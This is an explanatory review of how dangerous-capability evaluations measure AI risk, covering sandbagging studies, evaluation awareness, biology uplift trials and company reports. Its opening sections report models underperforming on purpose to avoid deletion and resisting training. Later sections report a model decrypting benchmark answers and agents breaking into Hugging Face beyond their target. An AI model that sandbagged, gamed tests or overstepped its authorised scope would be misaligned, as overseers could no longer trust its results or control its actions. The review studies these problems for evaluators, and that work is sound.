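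Some experiments fall between the two, because the researchers gave the model a reason to fail but did not tell it to. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes one in which a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half of its answers right. It scored lower than it did without this information, and it mentioned the need to underperform in its reasoning. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes another model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, without any instruction to preserve itself.

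Jang and colleagues tested leading models on WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test in a setting that resembled training, and varied how much reason the models had to underperform. When given little information about the consequences, most models answered honestly, refused, or knowingly gave wrong answers to avoid revealing something harmful. When the models were given much more information and a suggested strategy, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

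Deliberately wrong answers given for safety reasons could be a common problem in tests for dangerous capabilities. This behavior isn't scheming, and the model's developer may even approve of it, but it still lowers the score. Correcting for refusals doesn't help, because the model answers the questions instead of refusing. If the test lets the model write out its reasoning, reading it would reveal some of these cases.

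When the models had to find the information in files, the results were somewhat worse. A language model judged transcripts from twelve leading models and classed 23.3% of runs as deliberate resistance to training when the files were most informative, and 17.9% when they were least informative. Jang and colleagues conclude that current models don't resist training spontaneously. That conclusion seems a little too reassuring given the 17.9%, although even the least informative files told the models about their training, and the judge may have misread some motives. Many models also reasoned about holding back but didn't do it, much like GPT-4o mini in Chaudhary's experiment.

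### Recognising a test

To sandbag only on tests, a model would have to tell them from ordinary use, and models are getting better at this. In AISI's testing of Claude Opus 4.6, which IAPS cites, the model recognized evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so an evaluator who relied on such disclosures would miss most cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models' recognition rate rose from almost nothing to close to that of American models within a few months.

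Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal processing to look for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about how large these effects were or whether they made the model look better or worse.

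Other experiments show that the effect can go in either direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a dishonest shortcut. When the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that the newest models may change their behaviour in response to a test in a way that older ones didn't.

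*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports the opposite pattern at OpenAI, where six models behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose raised its score considerably, and giving it a false purpose lowered it. Some models seem to do badly because they misunderstand what the evaluator wants, which is a different problem from sandbagging and much easier to fix.

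Recognizing a test of ability can also raise a model's score on it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while answering questions that required hard-to-find facts from the web, worked out which benchmark they came from and decrypted the answers. A score obtained this way overstates the skill the test is supposed to measure, though decrypting the answers is itself impressive.

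None of these studies of test recognition measured whether a model gives worse answers when it recognizes a test for dangerous capabilities. Hsu and Arnesen could compare their tests with real use because OpenAI's models make similar decisions for users every day. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities have few ordinary requests to compare with, and would have to disguise their tests well enough that the model treated them as ordinary requests.

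## Trials with people: when good answers do not become results in the laboratory

The tests described so far score a model on its own or with software tools. Making a biological weapon also takes laboratory work, which a model can't do just by answering questions honestly and correctly. Researchers therefore run trials to measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with a model than without it. These trials provide the strongest evidence that question-answering tests can overstate danger.

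The usual explanation for a gap between answers and results is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera says this includes the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory procedures require. A baker can feel when to stop kneading, but "knead until elastic" won't help someone much if they have never touched dough. According to *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a correct laboratory protocol can fail because a novice doesn't know which setting to use or what to do when the expected bacteria don't grow.

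Tacit knowledge is skill that isn't held in words, like a typist's knowledge of the keyboard. In these trials, the person using the model may lack it, so a question-answering test could measure the model's knowledge accurately and still give a wrong estimate of what anyone could do with its answers.

### The Active Site trial

From June to August 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues reported the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

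The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. The companies' safety filters were off, so blocked requests can't explain the result.

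Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that can't replicate by itself, and measuring RNA. The middle three, the core tasks, together stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

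The table gives the share of each group that succeeded. The figures for single tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| DNA assembly (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

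The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues chose before the trial began. Four people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five without it. The trial's P-value of 0.759 means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would get at least four of the nine completions about 76% of the time.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The gap was widest in cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. That gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (P = 0.025), but one such result isn't surprising when researchers compare several tasks in two ways.

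Hong and colleagues also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps follow one another, so if more people in one group start a task, that group will tend to lead at the later steps too. Still, the result suggests that AI helped people get started, even if it didn't help them finish.

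### What nine completions can rule out

So few participants succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, six to five. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The team had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have meant about 12% of the AI group finishing. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have meant about 17% finishing.

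After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the data and the model's assumptions, the true figure has a 95% probability of lying between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible range) and an 85.5% probability of being above 1, meaning that AI makes success more likely. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with a 95% credible range of 0.69 to 2.35.

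Even the top of that last range would raise the internet group's 6.6% only to about 15%. The trial is therefore good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't enable most novices to do this work, but it does little to rule out a doubling of the small number who could. That increase might matter a great deal if millions of people had access to the models.

The trial was also easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and let people do them separately, so completing all three doesn't mean a participant could have built a virus alone. But participants couldn't ask anyone for help or study outside the sessions, and people paid by the hour may not try as hard as a determined attacker.

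### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares these forecasts with the outcome. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions. The table gives median forecasts of the share of trial participants who would complete all three core tasks.

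| Forecasters | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| 17 virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

At a 27% success rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, so four is far too few to explain by chance. The forecasters probably knew how well models were doing on biology questions and may have trusted those scores too much. But they overestimated the internet group as well, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard the work is for a beginner.

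The forecasts of relative improvement were more accurate. The overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is within the trial's confidence interval. The virologists were furthest off on both success rates, yet their medians imply a ratio of 1.33, almost exactly the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated. There were only 17 virologists, so this match could easily be luck.

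Forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the trial's results. They thought the risk would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. They evidently considered the trial relevant to the danger but far from conclusive.

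### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

The cell culture results don't fit very well with the explanation that the models gave good advice and the novices lacked the skill to follow it. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging cells by eye, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded anyway. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe.

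The AI group did slightly worse on DNA assembly. The first step needs no manual skill, as participants had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to join and by what method. In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having requested the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the problem seemed to be in the laboratory work.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reached a different view after reading the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 people left who could have succeeded, 12 did, a success rate of 41% instead of 21%.

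The models had often given incorrect advice at this step, so the trial's disappointing result came partly from bad answers, not only from people's difficulty in using good ones. Hong and colleagues had chosen the models for their high scores on biology tests, including one on this kind of DNA work. But experts write the questions in such tests and use the right technical terms. Novices write many poorly written prompts, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models performed much worse on prompts like that.

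If all 60 had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the whole AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful in their lab work. Even among those 29, 17 failed, so hand skill remained a serious obstacle.

In a similar but much smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days they had to put a ring of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a protein related to insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would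 produce a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour about one time in four.

After a second attempt, the AI group's total was four of five. The paper gives the internet group's total as three of five, but its counts add up to two. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so these totals partly reflect that help.

While designing the study, Romero-Severson and colleagues tried a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio. It repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1, though some participants then lost time reading its very long replies. A written test could easily miss both problems.

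Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies like theirs should focus on how AI helps or hinders people rather than on statistical significance. This approach makes sense for finding out why people fail, which is also why the notebooks from the Active Site trial were useful. It is less helpful to a company that must decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

### Large gains on a computer

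Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI and SecureBio, found much more uplift when novices worked entirely on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, with AI for some and without it for others. Another 47 people with a science background and programming experience did long coding tasks, usually one each, and some tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

Accuracy was about 5% for people without AI and about 17% for people with it, a little more than a threefold rise. Zhang and colleagues describe people with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The table shows four of these, with scores out of 1.

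| Test | Format | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all correct statements | 0.277 | 0.051 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Select all correct statements | 0.413 | 0.104 |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment design | Agent task | 0.778 | 0.167 |
| Long-Form Virology | Agent task | 0.534 | 0.582 |

Scores also rose on World-Class Bio, which asks for short answers, and on two single-answer multiple-choice tests. One agent task had the largest gain of all and the other had none, so the format of the test doesn't explain where AI helped. In Long-Form Virology, everyone received the published paper behind the task, so the internet group didn't have to find the key information. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes that result hard to interpret.

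Refusals hardly held these novices back. Of those with AI, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards.

Models alone often did better than novices who used them. On a select-all test of molecular biology, models alone scored 0.492 and novices using AI scored 0.253. On LAB-Bench, a single-option test, the scores were 0.605 and 0.422. A company that tested only the model would overestimate what these novices could get from it, even for work done entirely on a computer.

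One reason may be that the novices didn't know when to trust the models. About half expressed uncertainty when models gave different answers, and people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. An attacker could learn to defer more, so this part of the gap could close without any change in the models. But in the DNA assembly task the models were often wrong, so deferring to them would have been a mistake.

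People with AI did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, scoring 0.278 compared with 0.211 for the best model. But they could search the web, and a few of them recognised questions available online, so their higher score may not mean that they worked well with the AI.

Both trials used several of the same models at about the same time, so better models can't explain why only one found a large gain. In their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that hands-on work remains a substantial barrier. They also warn against comparing effect sizes across such different studies. For instance, the Active Site trial required success at three long tasks, while most of Zhang and colleagues' scores come from separate questions.

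Digital uplift may be fairly new. Chan and colleagues cite an earlier OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 improved answers about creating biological threats only slightly, and the improvement wasn't statistically significant. A RAND exercise from the same period found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model.

### What newer models might change

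The laboratory evidence is ageing quickly. Chan and colleagues' review dates from September 2026 but still relies on the large randomised laboratory trial that used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they expect future trials could find more uplift.

After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected little change. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if it did so in 2030. They made these forecasts before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis. That analysis gives some reason to forecast higher, but a better choice of DNA pieces would help only people who could also keep cells alive and produce the virus.

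The trial would be slow to repeat. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, writes in a post for METR that it took four people more than a year to set up and run, and that companies released four leading models while it was under way. It cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the cheaper tests that companies run on each new model.

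Some biosecurity researchers think these trials never offered much reassurance. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

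The cell culture results give Jia and colleagues some support, since many beginners learned a supposedly difficult skill within weeks. Brent and McKelvey's claim is harder to reconcile with the trial, because accurate guidance is only part of what a novice needs, and the models' guidance wasn't always accurate.

### Are novices the right people to study?

Critics of the Active Site trial object that it studied novices rather than people with training. Someone with training can ask a precise question, notice a wrong answer and carry out the advice, so trained people should benefit from a model well before beginners do. By the time a trial finds that models help novices do dangerous work, experts may have had that help for years. Past attackers also tended to have training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters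 in the US was probably a senior biodefence researcher.

Those who defend studying novices reply that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million wanted to kill on a huge scale, that would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with a biology PhD. With these numbers, the experts would be the larger threat only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

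The reply is weaker than it looks, because a ratio of 1,500 isn't absurd if a typical novice has almost no chance. Its assumption that experts and novices are equally likely to want to attack is also a guess. Still, the reply explains why a small rise in novices' success could matter more than a large rise in experts'. The two sides may be looking for different things, since trials with experts would give an earlier warning, while trials with novices show whether the number of possible attackers is about to grow.

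The Active Site trial provides little evidence about experts. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that AI was more helpful to people with more biology experience, but they tested this only for cell culture, and everyone in the trial was close to a beginner. Individual ability did seem to matter. At least 6.6% of the internet group succeeded at both DNA assembly and virus production. About 18% succeeded at the first and 12% at the second, so only about 2% would have managed both if success at one had been unrelated to success at the other.

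Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training may gain more than complete novices, because they can judge a model's output. They expect specialists, who already have the basic skills, to gain speed and help with troubleshooting. Uplift might therefore be greatest among people with intermediate training, who can use the advice and still need it.

Righetti regards trials with experts as essential but much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and dual-use work needs closer supervision. Experts also differ greatly from one another, so random assignment could easily produce unequal groups. Researchers could avoid this problem by giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten non-scientists.

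## What developers, researchers and regulators report and require

No company can run an eight-week laboratory trial on every model it releases, so each relies on a mix of cheaper tests. The table sorts the tests of three recent models by type, based on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) and Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a model specialised in code. In red teaming, people pose as attackers and try to get dangerous help from a model.

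| Model and subject | Question tests | Agent, design and prediction tasks | Tests with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, biology | Virology Capabilities Test | Two long virology tasks, DNA design, RNA design, virus-shell prediction | Red teaming by experts and non-experts, a team planning exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, cybersecurity | None | Four sets of tasks on flaws in real software | None |
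| GPT-Rosalind-6, biology | Four, on laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, biorisk knowledge and virology | Four, on proteins, viruses and plasmids | None listed |
| Code World Model, biology | Eight | None | None |
| Code World Model, cybersecurity | WMDP | Three sets of hacking challenges | None |

Counting tests doesn't show which of them decided the outcome. For Mythos 5.1, the deciding evidence in biology came from people.

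### High scores, but a threshold not crossed

Anthropic has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make a known weapon. It reaches the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached the first threshold, though it finds this hard to determine with certainty. It concluded that the model hasn't reached the second.

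Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, where Anthropic counts any score of at least 0.221, the experts' average, as notable. On the two long agentic virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, only slightly above the threshold of 0.80. It did badly on the DNA design task, but Anthropic plans to drop it because its scoring can reject designs that might work and accept designs that wouldn't.

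Two other tests, neither of them a quiz, bear on the second threshold. In the first, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of further sequences and designs new ones that should score highly. Its predictions beat the 90th percentile of scores from 57 people at the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, who had done the same task. In the second, the model estimates whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble. By reasoning alone, it did better than a simple use of a specialised protein model.

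Anthropic regards such results as necessary but not sufficient for crossing the threshold, and gave more weight to its red teamers' judgments. The red teamers rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. Reviewers reported that the model offered few new ideas, produced overly optimistic plans, and made errors that users without expertise tended not to notice.

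If the reviewers are right, the automated tests overstated how much the model could contribute to a real project, as they did in the trials with novices. But a handful of experts who disagree this much can't settle the question. They also mostly used an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that this version had the same weaknesses in a worse form, so the ratings may be too low for the final model.

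The planning exercise is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Only two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. The graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had an expert, and the best team without one beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the non-experts largely made up for their lack of expertise, which is close to what the second threshold describes. However, the teams only had to write a plan, and planning is one of the things language models do best.

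The RNA test may also understate the model's ability. Each attempt was limited to two hours and one million tokens, far below the limits at which AISI still saw hacking scores rise. When Anthropic gave models 24 hours, two million tokens and eight earlier attempts to learn from, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure.

Anthropic reached the same decision about Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's results from a similar exercise. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but objects that Anthropic hasn't said what result would have changed it. The objection is fair because, without such a figure, outsiders can't tell whether the company applies the same standard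 to each new model. The definition of a threshold can also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) updates the one for new biological and chemical weapons.

### Judging cyber ability by what models do

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1's cybersecurity capabilities entirely through agent tasks. In one task, the agent looks for a flaw in widely used software and then tries to exploit it. Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 found flaws at almost the same rate, in 78.7%, 80.0% and 79.4% of trials respectively. But the top grade is for taking control of the program, which Mythos 5.1 did 17 times, Mythos 5 did 13 times and Opus 5 did 4 times. A test that only measured whether the models found flaws would have missed most of the difference between them.

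Elicitation still made a small difference on another of these tests, ExploitBench, which awards up to 16 points for progress towards a working attack. The average score rose from 11.80 to 12.61 when the software prompted the model to continue each time it stopped early.

OpenAI has put a model in its highest risk category for cybersecurity. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), during testing led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them. Prepared questions could not have shown this, because nobody knew the answers.

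AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a similar test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI planted no route into the network, unlike the designers of most hacking challenges, and had the network's design reviewed for security. Both Astra models still broke in. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary user couldn't expect the same result.

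Models have also shown this kind of ability outside a planned test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The test measures what a model tends to do, not what it can do, so a model that scores 0% may still be able to break in.

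Agent tasks, like question tests, become less informative once models master them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and Anthropic has dropped an older hacking benchmark because its models had saturated it. Replacing question tests with agent tasks therefore helps only for a while, and evaluators have to keep writing harder tasks.

### OpenAI's biology tests and outside checks

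OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the biology tests the company uses to judge each of its two risk levels, High and Critical, from those it includes only for information. This helps readers see which results matter to the decision.

Some newer tests combine features of questions and tasks. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, in which the model reads a hypothesis and estimates how likely an experiment is to support it. The answer is a single number, as in a quiz, but the model can't have memorised the 21 experimental results because they come from seven academics who haven't yet shared them publicly. With only 21 results, a few lucky predictions could change the score noticeably.

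In EUREKA-Bench, the model must invent and program a new method for predicting biological data, and OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and novelty separately. An outside company, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out alone. OpenAI calls all three tests exploratory. They measure abilities that WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test leave out, but exploratory tests have no settled pass mark.

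SecureBio tested the same model with and without safeguards before its release. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. It also reports that an early version, tested with OpenAI's separate filters switched off, rarely refused a set of dual-use requests that earlier models had refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. As with GPT-5.6 Sol, an evaluator who saw only the later version would have had no score to report for that task.

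SecureBio received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. With so little time, an outside group can run only automated tests and short exercises, not a laboratory trial like Active Site's.

### The Code World Model

Meta's report on Code World Model is a useful case because the model's main strength is code, while most of the biology tests are multiple-choice. The model has 32 billion parameters, and anyone can download it. Meta compared it with three larger open models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add meaningfully to existing biological, chemical or cyber risks, and rated those risks "moderate".

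Code World Model scored 78.1% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 86.4% for Llama 4 Maverick. Meta also used seven other sets of biology questions, including two it had commissioned from outside experts. One of these has 400 questions about protocols for 15 low-risk organisms that resemble dangerous ones. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | Code World Model | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
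|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 78.1% | 86.4% | 83.2% | 86.3% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (101 questions without images) | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |
| Meta's protocol questions | 43.6% | 46.0% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
| BioLP-Bench (open-ended) | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Cybench (agent task) | 25.0% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 27.5% |

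Code World Model's rank among the models depended partly on the test. It came last on all three multiple-choice biology tests in the table, but it beat two of the other three models on BioLP-Bench, where models have to find the mistake in a laboratory protocol and describe it in their own words. Its lead over Qwen3-Coder on that test is larger than the margins of error.

The cyber results differ even more. Llama 4 Maverick scored highest on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and lowest on Cybench, while the reverse was true of gpt-oss-120b. With four models and 40 challenges, this reversal could be chance. On another agent test, breaking into ten practice machines, Llama completed the most intermediate steps, which is consistent with its top score on the questions. No model fully broke into any machine.

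To draw out the models' abilities, Meta tried several system prompts, allowed long answers, and used another language model to extract answers that Code World Model had put in the wrong format. In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts, but only 15 minutes for each and two basic tools. Meta acknowledges that these limits may have hidden some ability.

Meta also didn't retrain the model to remove refusals or add skills, because it assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is questionable because anyone can download and alter the model's weights, and OpenAI didn't assume this when it tested gpt-oss. Meta says it intends to try such retraining in future.

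It takes less evidence to show that a model is no more capable than others already available than to show how dangerous it is. If it is no more capable, releasing it adds little danger, even if all the models are dangerous. But the comparison is reliable only if the tests miss about the same amount of ability in every model, which is doubtful when one model specialises in code and the tests are multiple-choice. None of the biology tests measured whether the model could run biological software or write a program for a laboratory robot, both of which ABC-Bench tests. The closest was a set of multiple-choice questions about DNA sequences, which Meta ran with and without a Python tool.

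Meta's conclusion is probably still right. Qwen3-Coder also specialises in code and is about 15 times larger. Code World Model could use its coding skill in the hacking tests, and it showed no sign of unusual ability as an agent there. But the hacking results are indirect evidence about biology, where the direct evidence comes almost entirely from question tests.

### Do company reports support their claims?

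Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, argued in a 2025 essay that the companies' evaluation reports mostly didn't support their safety claims. In his view, companies rarely explained why results that often looked strong should count as evidence of safety, and they put too little effort into eliciting their models' capabilities. He noted that Google DeepMind had shared only six multiple-choice results on the biological and chemical risk of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six results couldn't support a claim of safety without further evidence, whether the scores were high or low.

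In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic answers part of this criticism by naming the weaknesses that decided the outcome and admitting that its confidence has fallen slightly because of the version its red teamers used. OpenAI now identifies the tests that inform each risk level, and SecureBio and AISI publish their own results. Such an explanation is still missing elsewhere, as in xAI's decision on Grok 4.6. As Mowshowitz's objection shows, even a company that explains its decision may not say in advance what would reverse it.

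### Old models in academic papers

Policymakers also learn about AI from academic research, which has a related problem. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) asked how far the models tested in research were behind the best one available when they were tested. They found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

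They measured the gap using Epoch AI's index of general ability, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap among the 12,668 papers they could score was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

The true gap may be smaller. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text gave the date of the evaluation, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the dates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the tested models were a median of 3.52 points behind the best. Estimated dates may have inflated the main result, or researchers who report dates may also be more careful to test recent models.

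Many papers also leave out how they tested the model. Of the papers on models that can reason at length, only 21.2% disclosed in their full text whether reasoning was on. Yet 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader could take "AI fails at diagnosis" to be about current systems even if the researchers had tested a small, older model without tools.

Several modest handicaps can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine choices, such as the model, its tools and its prompt, that each preserve 90% of the best possible performance. If their effects are independent, together they preserve 0.9<sup>9</sup>, or about 39%. In practice the effects aren't fully independent. For example, more computing can make up for a poor scaffold. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with better models, so they can't say how many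 of the published conclusions are wrong.

The audit covers ordinary uses of AI, not tests for dangerous capabilities. A company that tests its own newest model avoids the problem of outdated models, but it can still fail to report the tools, token budget and number of attempts that readers need to interpret a score. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist for reporting such details, which would work equally well for tests of dangerous capabilities.

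### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules on elicitation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply.

The code's chapter on safety and security allows many kinds of test, including question sets, task-based evaluations, red teaming and studies of human uplift. But companies that sign it also agree to do open-ended testing, keep the risk of under-elicitation low and guard against sandbagging. Their elicitation must at least match what realistic attackers could manage, for instance with scaffolds, tools, more computing and fine-tuning. A company that ran only a multiple-choice test, with no tools and a model that refused to answer,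 would struggle to meet that standard.

The code does let a company do less for a model that scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks than a reference model already shown to be safe, provided that no known difference between the two would be expected to make the new one materially riskier. Meta made a similar argument about Code World Model, although it declined to sign the code. Specialisation in programming could well be such a difference, so lower scores on biology questions might not be enough to qualify.

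American and British guidance is less demanding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted voluntary guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, but lets them choose the tests. In Britain, AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments gives advice on good research methods but is not legally binding.

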